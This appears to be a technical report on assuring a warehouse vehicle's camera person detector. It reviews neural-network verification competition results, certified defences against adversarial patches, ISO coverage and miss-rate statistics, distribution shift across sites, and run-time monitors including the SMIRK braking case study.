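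| Overall brightness by up to 0.004 | 94.4% |
| Overall brightness by up to 0.008 | 66.7% |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the 256 levels of an ordinary image are about 0.004 apart. The largest noise in the table is a fifth of that gap, less than the smallest change such an image can record in a pixel. Resizing an image can produce fractional levels, but a camera in a dim warehouse will normally produce more noise than this. The tool could handle brightness changes about ten times as large, probably because all the pixels shift together, so only one number varies.

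The Verification of Neural Networks Competition gives a broader picture, because its organisers run every tool on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025. Eleven took part in 2026. The table shows 2026 results for the overall winner, α,β-CROWN. "Disproved" means the tool found a counterexample.

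| Benchmark | Network | Input values | Cases | Proved | Disproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO | Cut-down YOLOv2 detector | 8,112 | 72 | 66 | 0 |
| CCTSDB-YOLO | About 100,000 parameters | 2 that vary | 39 | 11 | 28 |
| Collins Aerospace | 1.8 million parameters | 1.2 million | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| VGGNet16 | Classifier with 138 million parameters | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| MetaRoom | Classifiers of indoor objects | 5,376 | 100 | 93 | 6 |
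| Traffic signs | Binarized classifiers | 2,700 to 12,288 | 45 | 0 | 36 |

The YOLO result is a clear advance. *ROSAR* (2024), a paper on sonar detectors, had described formal analysis of detectors of realistic size as "in most cases infeasible". In 2026, α,β-CROWN usually needed about two seconds for each YOLO proof, out of the five minutes allowed. But the benchmark's designers had replaced the main part of YOLOv2 with a much smaller network and trained it to resist perturbations. Ladner and colleagues also don't give the size of the perturbations, so we can't tell whether 66 out of 72 is impressive or trivial. The team behind α,β-CROWN designed the benchmark, but this probably gave their tool little advantage, since two other tools proved 64 cases each.

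The Collins Aerospace network takes about as many input values as a 640 by 640 colour image. Four tools found counterexamples in all six cases, so the network was not stable in any of them. The benchmark therefore doesn't show whether the tools could have proved stability in a network of that size. The organisers had not yet received a description of this benchmark or of CCTSDB-YOLO, so it is unclear how serious the failures were.

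A large number of parameters doesn't by itself prevent a proof. On VGGNet16, α,β-CROWN settled 15 of the 18 cases in under half a minute each and the other three in about 18 minutes each. The perturbations ranged from a single pixel to the whole image, so some cases were much easier than others.

The MetaRoom perturbations represent small physical movements of the camera. Ladner and colleagues give 0.01 millimetres as an example. The warehouse vehicle travels 20,000 times as far between two images.

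To verify practical YOLO networks, Liu and colleagues estimate the range of the network's outputs under a chosen distribution of perturbations, formally verify duplicate suppression within that range, and repeat the process to make the range less pessimistic. *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* therefore covers duplicate suppression, which the competition benchmark leaves out. But the guarantee is probabilistic, because the output range comes from a distribution, not the worst case. The guarantee suits sensor noise, which a developer can measure, better than an attacker who searches for a single harmful change.

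An assessor who relies on a proof also has to trust the program that produced it. On a benchmark of small vision transformers, another type of image classifier, a tool called ACT reported that it had proved all 200 cases, in a little over a second each, while another tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 123. The benchmark's designers had removed the cases in which an attack found a counterexample, so a faulty tool that always answered "proved" could have received full marks. ACT may have a better method for these networks, but the organisers penalised ten of its answers on other benchmarks. They eventually want tools to produce proofs that others can check.

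### Why these proofs don't cover patches

On a 640 by 640 image, a patch that covers 5% of the area changes 20,480 pixels. Its designer can give each of them any colour, so a white pixel can become black, a change of 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual stability property limits the change in every pixel to the same value, ε. To include every possible patch on a white shirt, ε has to be 1, the largest value on the scale, even though the other 95% of the pixels stay the same.

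No useful detector could satisfy that property. At ε = 1, the region contains every possible image, including photographs of empty aisles. Even at ε = 0.5, it contains a uniformly grey image, because no pixel value is more than 0.5 from the middle of the scale. The detector would have to report a person in that blank image. Raising ε until the region covers patches therefore can't solve the problem, even with faster tools.

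Guarantees from randomised smoothing assume a limit on the total change to the image instead of on the change to each pixel. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) used the method in *Detection as Regression* for what they describe as the first certified defence for detectors that works with any model and needs no extra training. They run the detector on many noisy copies of an image and take the median of each output, such as the position of a box's left edge. An average would not give the same guarantee, because a few extreme outputs can shift it a long way.

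The total change, δ, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all input values. If the added noise has standard deviation σ, the median for the changed image must lie between two percentiles of the outputs for the original image:

Φ(−δ/σ) and Φ(δ/σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a number of standard deviations into a percentile. When δ equals σ, the limits are roughly the 16th and 84th percentiles. If the left edge of a worker's box is at pixel 98 for the lower percentile and 103 for the upper, no change of total size σ can move the median outside that range.

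Suppose σ and δ are both 0.25. If the allowed change is spread evenly over a 640 by 640 colour image, each value can change by about 0.0002. The 5% patch can change 61,440 colour values by up to 1 each, so covering it requires a δ of about 248, nearly 1,000 times the 0.25 limit. At that δ, the two percentiles are practically 0 and 100, and the guarantee no longer restricts the box.

### Defences certified against patches

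A property written for patches puts no limit on the changed pixels but keeps the rest of the image fixed. If *R* is the area under the patch, the property is:

for all *x′* that equal *x* outside *R*, the detector finds the person

The developer must prove this for every position the patch could take. A patch of 143 by 143 pixels, about 5% of the image, has 248,004 possible positions, and more than 61,000 values can vary freely at each one.

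Certified defences avoid that calculation by changing the detector so that part of it never receives the patch. Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, do this with masks that don't depend on knowing the patch's shape, size or location. A simplified version has four steps:

1. Make several copies of the image and cover a different part of each, such as everything to the left of a certain line.
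2. Run an ordinary detector on every copy.
3. Combine the boxes from all copies and remove duplicates.
4. To certify the result for a person in a test image, check every patch position in turn. For each one, some copy must hide the whole patch and still let the detector find the person.

The copy that hides the patch looks the same whatever the pattern is. The guarantee therefore covers all patterns, including those made by an attacker who knows exactly how the defence works. Large networks can also be certified, because the developer only has to run the detector, not analyse its parameters. The certified recall is the share of people in a test set who pass the fourth step. People who fail it may still be detected, but without a guarantee.

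*DetectorGuard* (2021) pairs an ordinary detector with an image classifier designed to resist patches. The classifier marks areas that appear to contain an object, and the system checks whether the detector has reported a matching box for each area. If a patch hides a worker from the detector but the classifier still marks the area, the system raises an alarm. On the warehouse vehicle, the alarm could trigger the protective stop. In tests on three public image collections, the defended system performed almost as well as leading detectors on unaltered images.

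Both guarantees depend on a threat model, a set of assumptions about the attack, such as the number and size of patches. ObjectSeeker's guarantee covers attacks with a single patch, so two workers in patterned vests could fall outside it.

A limit on patch size also implies a minimum distance, because a patch covers more of the image as the vehicle approaches. With a 640 by 640 camera and a 90-degree field of view, a 40 cm square, the size used in the 2019 cardboard tests, covers 1% of the image at 2 metres and 4% at 1 metre. A certificate for patches of up to 1% would therefore apply only at 2 metres or more. This is still useful when the wearer is visible from far away, since the vehicle needs 1 metre to stop. But if the wearer steps out 1.3 metres ahead, the square covers 2.4% of the image and the certificate doesn't apply.

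Patterned clothes are a more basic problem for masking. A mask that hides a patterned shirt and trousers also hides most of the worker, so the detector would have to recognise a person from little more than a head and hands. If the pattern covers the whole visible body, the mask leaves nothing to detect.

Masking can also cause more needless stops. Suppose the defence uses 60 masked copies of each image and the detector reports a non-existent person in one copy out of 10,000. At ten images a second, a detector without the defence would cause a false alarm about every 17 minutes. With the defence, it would cause one about every 17 seconds if errors in the copies were independent. The developer can require higher confidence for boxes found in masked copies, but the detector will then find fewer real people in them, and certified recall will fall.

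### Can a developer use the high-requirement methods today?

ISO/IEC TR 5469 lists three main methods at its high level: formally checked robust training, formally checked smoothing, and evaluation of the maximum safe radius. A developer can attempt all three on a deployable person detector, but the guarantees are too limited to support a protective stop by themselves.

Training a network so that tools can verify it reduces its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for a classifier of small images, trained to withstand changes of up to 2 levels out of 255 in every pixel value. It was correct on 84% of unaltered images and provably correct under all such changes on 66%. For a version trained to withstand changes of up to 8 levels, the figures were 57% and 35%. A person detector with a similar loss of accuracy would miss many more people in ordinary conditions, and that would outweigh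 the benefit of protection against slight noise.

Smoothing works with large networks but requires many runs. With 1,000 noisy copies per image, a vehicle that takes ten images a second needs 10,000 detector runs a second. Using fewer copies makes the estimated percentiles less certain. The detector also has to recognise people in noisy images, which may be hardest when they are distant and appear small, which is also when the vehicle has the most time to stop.

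For a full-size detector, a developer can usually find only a range for the maximum safe radius. A successful proof gives the lower limit, and a counterexample gives the upper one. If a tool proves stability at 0.0004 and an attack causes a miss at 0.02, the maximum safe radius could be anywhere between those values, a fifty-fold range. Because ISO/IEC TR 5469 sets no minimum radius, even a range this wide might count as an evaluation. An assessor should ask for both limits and compare them with the noise measured from the vehicle's camera.

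Supporters of formal methods can reply that verification finds faults even when it can't prove a whole detector safe. Raviv, Elboher and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of Object Detection*, adapted verification tools for classifiers to work on detectors and found vulnerabilities. Cohen and colleagues found that a slight brightness change could seriously affect their runway network when the aircraft was far away, and suggested a safety net or further training. The low bound on IoU in that case is a warning rather than a counterexample, because the calculated coordinate ranges may include boxes that the network would never produce. But the developer can use it to identify which distances to investigate.

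*ROSAR* points out that attacks can find many of the same faults without any proof. The 2026 competition included SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that starts with a standard attack. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark of image classifiers, it found all 33 of the counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found, but it proved none of the stable cases, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. Proof is therefore useful mainly for the assurance it gives when an attack has found nothing, since an attack can miss a fault. In the DeepCert test, for example, the attack missed a case found by the proof tool, in which the classifier mistook a truck for a car.

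That assurance can support a narrow claim in a safety case. For example, a developer might prove that no brightness change up to a certain size makes the detector miss the worker in any of 500 chosen scenes, and use tests to cover posture, clothing and patches. Changes in brightness, contrast or uniform haze are the best candidates for proof, because only one or two numbers vary. The proved range must be at least as wide as the variation measured on the site. For the runway network, a third of the images lacked a proof even at a brightness change of two levels out of 255, and a cloud passing over a warehouse skylight can cause a much larger change.

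## Whether testing over a declared domain answers distribution shift

Current proofs can't cover changes in posture, clothing or viewing angle, so most of the evidence for a person detector has to come from tests. A test shows only how the detector handled the images in it. To conclude anything about other images, developers need a description of what the detector may encounter and a reason to believe the test images represent it.

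### From a declared domain to a miss rate

ISO/IEC 24029, ISO/IEC TR 5469 and ISO/PAS 8800 share a method for this, and a developer can use the results in a UL 4600 safety case. For the warehouse vehicle, the method would have five steps:

1. Declare the domain, for example one building, certain light levels, and people who stand, walk, crouch or lie down.
2. Divide the domain into features, such as light and posture, and each feature into levels.
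3. Collect test images that cover the levels and their important combinations.
4. Run the detector and count the misses.
5. Infer from the count how often the detector will miss people in use.

According to the Bureau of Indian Standards reprint of ISO/IEC TR 5469, developers can define the boundary of the domain either as a space of inputs or as a profile of real-world use. Only a profile is enough for the last step, because it includes how often each situation occurs. The overall miss rate is a weighted average:

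miss rate = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …

Each *w* is the share of encounters in one part of the domain, and each *p* is the miss rate there. Suppose the detector misses one standing person in 100,000 and one crouching person in 1,000. If 1% of encounters involve someone crouching, the detector misses about 2 people in 100,000 overall. In an aisle with low shelves, where 20% of encounters involve someone crouching, the same detector misses about 21 in 100,000, about ten times as many.

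The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 protects well against changes in how often each part of the domain occurs, because every part must meet its own threshold. The overall miss rate is a weighted average of the rates in the parts, so if the detector misses at most one person in 100,000 in every part, the overall rate can't exceed that, whatever the proportions. However, this takes a lot of testing, because each part needs enough test data of its own.

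### Covering combinations of features

The stop-sign example for ISO/PAS 8800 has six features with 4, 4, 4, 3, 3 and 3 levels, which gives 1,728 combinations. Hawkins asks for data on every viable one. The German collection has about 52,000 images in 43 classes, or roughly 1,200 per class, so an average class could not cover all 1,728 combinations even if every image showed a different one. Ten features with four levels each would give more than a million combinations.

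Annex C.3 of ISO/IEC TR 5469 acknowledges that checking every combination is likely to be unrealistic. It suggests combinatorial testing, a software engineering method in which testers cover all combinations of a few features at a time. Like the list of robustness methods in Annex C.5, it has three levels, each adding to the one below.

| Requirements | Coverage in Annex C.3 |
|---|---|
| Low | Some data for each attribute linked to a major risk, and for combinations that pose a serious risk |
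| Middle | In principle, pairwise coverage of the particularly relevant risk factors |
| High | A coverage standard for each risk, such as pairwise or triple-wise, chosen according to the system's use and the severity of the risk |

Pairwise coverage means that for any two features, every pair of levels occurs together in at least one test case. Rain and fog have four levels each, so they form 16 pairs. Each case contains only one of these, so the stop-sign detector needs at least 16 cases. The number of cases can stay small because each case covers one pair of levels for every two features, 15 pairs in all.

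Software testers like this method because many bugs appear when one or two settings take particular values, but it can miss failures that depend on three settings. The six features have 847 three-way combinations, and each test case contains 20 of them, so 16 cases cover at most 320 and leave at least 62% untested.

A pairwise test set could pair dense fog with darkness, and each of those with a half-hidden sign, without any image showing all three. Hawkins's developers added this kind of combination to their verification images because it is difficult. Triple-wise coverage would include it, but needs at least 64 cases.

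Coverage also doesn't establish a miss rate. Detecting a worker crouching in dim light in one photograph doesn't show that the detector usually finds such workers. Annex C.4 therefore deals with diversity within each case. At the middle level, developers estimate how often each case occurs and check that the data roughly match those frequencies. If they can't get enough training data for a case, they may loosen the coverage standard and check the case individually in system tests against the original standard. This is sensible for a case that can't be photographed often, but a few system tests can't establish that its miss rate is low.

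### How many trials a miss rate needs

If a detector misses a share *p* of people, the probability of no misses in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers who see no misses can rule out, with 95% confidence, any *p* for which that probability is below 5%. The largest *p* they can't rule out is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With one miss, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*.

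The last column below uses the earlier fleet of 100 vehicles, which has 20,000 encounters in a 20-hour working day.

| Upper bound on the miss rate | Trials needed with no misses | Trials needed with one miss | Fleet time with no misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 3 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 | 15 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 47 million | About 4 years |

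The bottom row is the target for safety integrity level 2. Dividing the domain multiplies the number of trials needed. Showing a miss rate below one in 1,000 for each of 1,728 combinations would take about 5.2 million trials, and a tighter bound would take proportionally more. In practice, testers have to choose between dividing the domain finely and setting a strict bound for each part.

Testers also have to know whether a person was present in each trial. ISO/IEC TR 5469 suggests comparing the output with that of another system, which avoids labelling everything by hand. But it warns that this is unlikely to reveal missing scenarios if both systems learned from the same data. If those data contained nobody lying down, both networks could miss a worker who was lying down, and the comparison would not reveal the error.

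### Why video frames aren't independent trials

A camera that takes ten images a second produces 3,000 in five minutes, but 3,000 such images of one worker would not justify claiming a miss rate below one in 1,000. The images show the same person in the same clothes under the same lamps. If the detector finds the worker in one image, it will probably find them in the next, so the next image adds little information.

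Survey statisticians have a formula for a similar problem, in which they interview several members of each household. If *n* images come in groups of *m*, and the results within a group have correlation *r*, the images are worth roughly

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. Suppose testers collect 300,000 images in encounters of 100 images each, with a correlation of 0.5. These are worth about 5,900 independent trials. With no misses, the bound is then about one in 2,000, whereas a tester who counted every image would claim one in 100,000.

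Large datasets can be just as repetitive. *BMD-45* (2026), a paper on traffic cameras, reports that the older UA-DETRAC dataset has 1.21 million labelled boxes but only 8,200 different vehicles. That is nearly 150 boxes per vehicle. A detector that found every box would seem to have a miss rate below one in 400,000. Counting each vehicle only once raises that bound to about one in 2,700.

Even separate encounters may not be independent. The fleet's 20,000 daily encounters might involve the same 200 employees, all in the same company jacket. Testers therefore need to choose what to count based on the claim, such as people for a claim about new people or buildings for a claim about new buildings.

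Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, took this approach with images from mountain search exercises. A standard detector, YOLO11n, found 45.1% of 3,091 people at 15 locations absent from its training data. One location contained 1,312 of the people. If each person were an independent trial, the 95% interval would be about 43% to 47%. Venkat and Anjali resampled whole locations instead and got 38% to 61%, about as wide as the interval expected from 70 independent people.

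### When the test data don't resemble use

All these statistics depend on the assumption in clause 10.2.5 of ISO/IEC TR 5469 that the test data resemble the data in use. The reason is easy to see in symbols. Let *m*(*x*) be 1 if the network misses the person in image *x* and 0 if it doesn't. Then

miss rate in tests = Σ *P*test(*x*) × *m*(*x*)

miss rate in use = Σ *P*use(*x*) × *m*(*x*)

*P*test and *P*use are the probabilities of each image in testing and in use. The network is the same in both, so *m*(*x*) doesn't change. Distribution shift means that *P*use differs from *P*test. A confidence bound from testing applies only to the miss rate under *P*test, and more trials from the same source don't extend it to *P*use. For example, thirty million encounters recorded on the day shift give a very precise estimate of the day-shift miss rate but leave the night-shift rate unknown.

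How much the tests help depends on what has shifted.

| Shift | Warehouse example | What the tests show |
|---|---|---|
| Along a declared feature, within the tested levels | More people crouch than in the test set | The miss rate at each level, from which developers can recalculate the total |
| Along a declared feature, beyond the tested levels | Half the lamps fail | That the vehicle is outside its domain, but not its miss rate there |
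| Along an undeclared feature | Staff start wearing hooded coats | Nothing, unless the test images happened to include hoods |
| Drift over time | The lens gradually clouds over | The miss rate at the time of the test |

The evidence is strongest for declared features, because the developer can act on it. For example, the vehicle could slow down when light falls below a certain level, leaving only the problem of measuring the light.

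Undeclared features are the hardest to handle, because a test set can cover every listed feature and still be unrepresentative. *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation* (2026) replaced the digital models of the people in computer-generated scenes while keeping their positions, the cameras, the lighting and the surroundings fixed, and the share of people found by a YOLO detector rose by about 17 percentage points. A developer who had listed only light, distance and posture would have had no reason to expect any change. The detector had been trained on COCO, a large general image collection, and then adapted with only 200 further images, so one adapted with more data might vary less.

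Real pedestrians differ in ways that developers could overlook. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) tested pedestrian detectors and found higher miss rates for people with their legs together than for people in mid-stride. Miss rates were also higher for people seen from the side and for people whose lower body was hidden. A warehouse worker who stands still to read a label, half behind a pallet, may be harder to detect for all three reasons. A developer could declare "standing" as one level of posture and test it only with images of people standing with their feet apart.

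The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 offers a partial remedy. Developers can divide the domain from the top down and also work upwards from field data and failures to find kinds of perturbation they hadn't considered, which makes the list of perturbations more complete over time. For a protective stop, however, the most informative failures are those where the vehicle doesn't stop for someone.

Clause 8.4.2 of ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes two forms of **drift over time**. In data drift, the inputs come to differ from the training data. In concept drift, the correct response to an input changes. The clause gives the example of a model that judges the safe distance to an operator and becomes wrong when someone increases the machine's speed. If the warehouse vehicle's speed rose from 2 to 3 metres per second, its stopping distance would grow from 1 metre to 2.25 metres with the same braking force. A network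 trained to report people within stopping distance would then report them too late, even though the images would look the same as before.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 advises developers to look for sources of data drift during risk analysis and plan measures against them. It also states that models can drift even after a systematic and comprehensive analysis. Retraining may restore performance, but it produces a different network, so the earlier test results do not apply to it directly.

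The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 would require regular tests while a system is in use, which would limit how long drift can go unnoticed. It is less clear about whether developers must test for shift before release. They would have to document whether they are assessing robustness inside the intended domain or on out-of-distribution inputs, which seems to let them assess only in-domain robustness. The draft's definition of out-of-distribution robustness includes data in different proportions, yet it describes distribution-shift robustness under the heading for in-domain assessment. ISO/IEC could remove the ambiguity by requiring at least one test on data from a place or period absent from the training data.

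### Person detectors at new sites

Testing a detector on recordings kept out of its training can change the result considerably. Venkat and Anjali used a public set of thermal images taken by drones, in which the published training and test sets contain frames from the same recordings. A very small detector found 32.7% of the people in the published test set. When they kept whole blocks of recordings out of training, it found 12.3%, and its false alarms rose from 0.11 to 0.18 per frame.

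Venkat and Anjali label the result exploratory. They inferred the recording blocks from frame numbers and used some of the held-out frames to choose one of the detector's settings. Their network had only 46,000 parameters, and larger networks may lose less. The direction of the result is still credible, because neighbouring frames are nearly copies of each other. In the version of the mountain-search images they used, 66 of the 103 published test images were exact copies of training images.

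*Beyond the Performance Illusion* (2026) found a similar pattern in VisDrone, another collection of drone images. With a random division into training and validation images, a small YOLO network had a mean average precision of 38.0% in validation and 29.1% on the separate test set. On images of wheat, the gap between validation and test was 18.5 points with a random division and 7.5 points when the researchers kept related images together. Careful division gives the developer a more accurate estimate of the detector's performance, though it doesn't improve the detector much.

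Thresholds may not transfer to new sites either. Venkat and Anjali set YOLO11n's confidence threshold at one location to allow 0.5 false alarms per frame, but at new locations the detector produced 0.87. An earlier run with the same training method produced 1.70. A warehouse operator who faced three times the expected number of needless stops might ask for a higher threshold, which would make the detector miss more people.

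A larger network doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *HitoMi-Cam* (2025) compared detectors in an ordinary scene and in a simulated search-and-rescue scene. Between the two, average precision fell from 0.864 to 0.506 for YOLOv5n, the smallest YOLO model tested, and from 0.978 to 0.536 for YOLOv5x, the largest. The larger model's advantage shrank from 0.114 to 0.030, so a developer who compared the two models only in the ordinary scene would have overestimated that advantage in the rescue scene. A new scene doesn't always lower precision, though. In a third scene, the medium-sized YOLOv5m scored 0.974, slightly more than in the ordinary one.

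These studies mostly concern drones and rescue, and people seen from above look different from people in an aisle. Evidence from industry is more limited but supports the same conclusion. *Dataset Curation for a Domain-specific People Detection System* reports that leading detectors perform much worse in ports, where people work near automated cranes, and attributes this to the mismatch with standard training data.

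Comparisons between datasets can also exaggerate shift. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) points out that datasets name and divide objects differently, so a detector can be marked wrong for a reasonable label. This matters less for people than for types of van, but datasets may still differ on whether a cyclist counts as a person. Comparisons within one dataset, such as Venkat and Anjali's, avoid most of the problem.

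### Whether a fixed workplace is narrow enough

A manufacturer can reply that a warehouse is much simpler than a road or a mountainside. The operator controls the lamps, the floor markings, the camera and who may enter, and can require everyone to wear the same vest. In the earlier formula for the overall miss rate, (1 − *e*)*p* + *eq*, these controls reduce *e*, the share of encounters outside the tested conditions.

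Amazon researchers Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) provide some support in *Enhancing Computer Vision Model Generalization in Warehouse Facilities*. They trained models in a laboratory to spot anomalies in the forks of vertical lifting systems. With carefully chosen camera positions, image triggers and model combinations, the models generalised to a variety of warehouses without retraining at each one. The pallet carrier differs because its camera moves and nobody can standardise the people in front of it, whereas Amazon's camera was fixed and the company knew what the forks should look like.

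Jayawickrama, Toikka and Ojala (2026) report a closer case in *Person Detection and Tracking from an Overhead Crane LiDAR*. They mounted a laser sensor on a crane in an indoor workspace and adapted detectors originally trained on driving data. They needed only 30 labelled scans showing three people, with 29 scans for training and one for validation. On 76 further scans with ten new people, the best detectors reached an average precision of 0.84 within 5 metres and 0.97 within 1 metre.

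This is encouraging evidence that a little local data can help a lot, but the test included too few people to reveal much about rare misses. Even if a detector had found all ten people in every scan, a sample of ten independent people would only show, with 95% confidence, that it misses fewer than about 26% of new people. The new people were also in the same workspace, so the test doesn't show how the detector would perform under another crane.

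Testing at a fixed site can also miss important conditions. *OpenVeil* (2026) describes a tool that finds and obscures people in video recordings of animals. Its test set contains 172 people in 52 frames, all in colour. None of the 217 infrared frames shows a person, so the set can reveal false alarms at night but not missed people. Warehouse testers would have the same problem if few people worked at night, when an unexpected person in an aisle might be especially hard to detect.

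Testing over a declared domain also faces practical obstacles. Ports often count as critical infrastructure, and *Dataset Curation for a Domain-specific People Detection System* reports that privacy concerns often rule out collecting and labelling new images there. *Firefly*, a paper on sensors for factory vehicles, describes manufacturing as one of the hardest settings for collision avoidance, partly because production sites vary so much. Variation between sites counts most against a manufacturer who reuses one site's results elsewhere. It doesn't refute a claim about a single site with its own tests.

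For a single site, the operator can measure *e*, at least for declared features. Suppose the miss rate *q* outside the tested conditions is one in 100. If one encounter in 100,000 fell outside the domain, those encounters alone would use up the level 2 allowance of one in ten million. To show that they are rarer than that, the operator needs about 300,000 independent encounters, all inside the domain, which the fleet could record in 15 days. This is far more practical than running 30 million trials of the detector. But data from 15 days in June wouldn't cover winter light or winter coats, and the operator still has to justify the figure for *q*.

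The check also works only for conditions that someone can recognise as outside the domain, such as an aisle that a light meter shows is too dark. No instrument can detect that a feature is missing from the list. Site-specific tests help because they include the site's own floors, racks and clothing, whether or not anyone has listed them. These tests should therefore cover ordinary working days as well as staged scenes, and run long enough to include visitors, night shifts and a change of season.

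A manufacturer with many customers would prefer to test a detector once and sell it everywhere. In estimating how often the detector would miss its target at new sites, each warehouse counts as one trial. If the detector met its target at 15 randomly chosen warehouses, the manufacturer could say with 95% confidence only that it would miss the target at fewer than about 18% of others. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 warehouses without a failure. Until a manufacturer has results on that scale, each new site needs its own acceptance test, and the operator needs to repeat it after changes such as new lamps, a different camera or another kind of protective clothing.

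## Whether run-time monitoring and system design close the gap

Site tests reduce surprises, but the vehicle will still encounter people and conditions that nobody tested. Engineers can therefore add protection that works while the vehicle is moving. A run-time monitor checks the detector's inputs, internal states or outputs and triggers a safe response when they seem abnormal. Engineers can also design the system so that a different part protects people whether or not the detector works.

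### Monitors, supervisors and voting in ISO/IEC TR 5469

Clause 10.2 of ISO/IEC TR 5469, as reprinted by the Bureau of Indian Standards, describes three arrangements. In the first, a monitor switches control from the network to a simpler fallback designed without AI. On the warehouse vehicle, the fallback could cut the drive power.

An input monitor is meant to recognise images unlike the training data. According to the clause, simple limits on inputs are unlikely to detect gaps in that data. Suppose the training images show people standing in both bright and dim light, but crouching only in bright light. A monitor that checks light and posture separately will accept an image of a worker crouching in dim light, because dim light and crouching each appear in the training data, even though they never appear together.

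A monitor can check the network's outputs against known limits or another model. If the network detects a worker 3 metres ahead and then nobody a tenth of a second later, the monitor can keep the brakes on, because a person can't disappear that quickly. This doesn't help if the network never detected the worker. A monitor can also use the network's internal states or confidence, but according to the clause, classifiers "often fail silently by providing incorrect but confident outputs".

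The monitor must also react while the vehicle can still stop. A monitor that needs three images to reach a decision will be too late for a worker who steps out 1.3 metres ahead, because the vehicle then has at most two images.

In the second arrangement, a supervisor restricts the network's commands to a safe range. For example, with 0.5 metres of free space, the warehouse vehicle must travel no faster than about 1.4 metres per second to stop in time. A supervisor with a distance sensor could enforce this limit whatever the network commands. However, ISO/IEC TR 5469 warns that simple limits can make the whole system behave like the limiter. If the supervisor treats every pallet as a person, the manufacturer gains little from a camera that can distinguish pallets from people.

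The third arrangement is redundancy with voting, and its miss rate depends heavily on the voting rule. Suppose three networks each miss one person in 1,000, independently of each other. If one detection is enough to stop the vehicle, the system misses one person in a billion. Requiring two of the three to agree reduces needless stops, but the system then misses about three people in a million, or 3,000 times as many, because two networks that miss a person outvote the one that detects them.

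Both figures assume independent errors. To make shared errors less likely, the clause suggests using different teams, training data, labelling rules and sensors. It also suggests using simulation to show that the networks have no common cause of failure, but a simulation can show this only for the scenes it contains.

### Why a missed person is hard to notice

When a detector mistakes a pallet for a person, a monitor can examine the box it drew, but a missed worker may leave no box or low score to examine, and the output then looks the same as for an empty aisle.

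*SAM3-O2D2* (2026) shows how well a monitor can work when the detector has drawn a box. It uses a second image model to check each object that the detector reports. At one setting, the monitor wrongly accepted 6.56% of unfamiliar objects and rejected 5.00% of detections that it should nominally have accepted. Most of those rejections were justified, because the detector had named the wrong object or drawn a box where there was no object. An engineer could instead use the second model to search the whole image for people, but it would then be a second detector and would also miss some people. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) offers a benchmark that also counts the unknown objects that detectors overlook.

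Low confidence is a poor warning that a detector has missed something. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, tried to use it to identify laser scans with missed road users, and the results were worse than random guessing. This is probably because busy scenes contain more objects to miss and also more objects that the detector finds with high confidence.

### SMIRK, a monitor that blocks the brake

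SMIRK is an emergency-braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. Borg and colleagues published a complete safety case for its learned component in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* in 2022, together with the code and data. A simulated radar finds an object and calculates the time to collision. If that time is under 4 seconds, a YOLO network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If the network finds one, a monitor examines that part of the image, and the car brakes only if the monitor accepts it.

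The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs familiar images well, so a large error suggests that the image is unfamiliar. It is meant to prevent "ghost braking", or emergency braking for something that isn't a pedestrian. The developers considered this hazard almost impossible for the driver to control, whereas a driver can still brake for a pedestrian whom SMIRK misses.

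The operational design domain was deliberately limited to a country road in clear daylight, speeds up to 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who had to be upright. Engineers who had not developed the network tested it on 208,884 simulated images. These showed a woman in business clothes, a child, a construction worker, cubes and pyramids, none of which had appeared in training.

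| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The first two rows give shares of all images, including some without a pedestrian. The detector alone produced too many false detections. The monitor solved that problem and rejected every cube and pyramid, but it also caused the system to miss pedestrians within 50 metres about 18 times as often.

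More than 90% of the additional misses involved the construction worker, for whom misses rose from 54 images to 2,600. The monitor was trained on three figures in casual or business clothes, so it probably treated work clothes as an anomaly. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it also keeps rejecting it, so one wrong rejection can prevent it from braking for that person at all.

Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements. However, the written requirement in the last row allows 1%, while their evaluation used a limit of 3%. With the monitor, SMIRK meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit.

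The developers also tested the whole system in 25 pedestrian scenarios, chosen from 2,430 possible combinations of conditions so that every pair of conditions was covered. SMIRK braked in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. Four scenarios featured the construction worker, and SMIRK braked each time, so these tests alone would not have revealed the monitor's weakness.

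Borg and colleagues argued that the learned component was safe within its narrow domain, but said that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. They had not systematically analysed which parts of the safety case would apply there. They also excluded deliberate attacks, and acknowledged that more realistic radar signals might have changed the results. The autoencoder was unreliable at close range, so they switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away.

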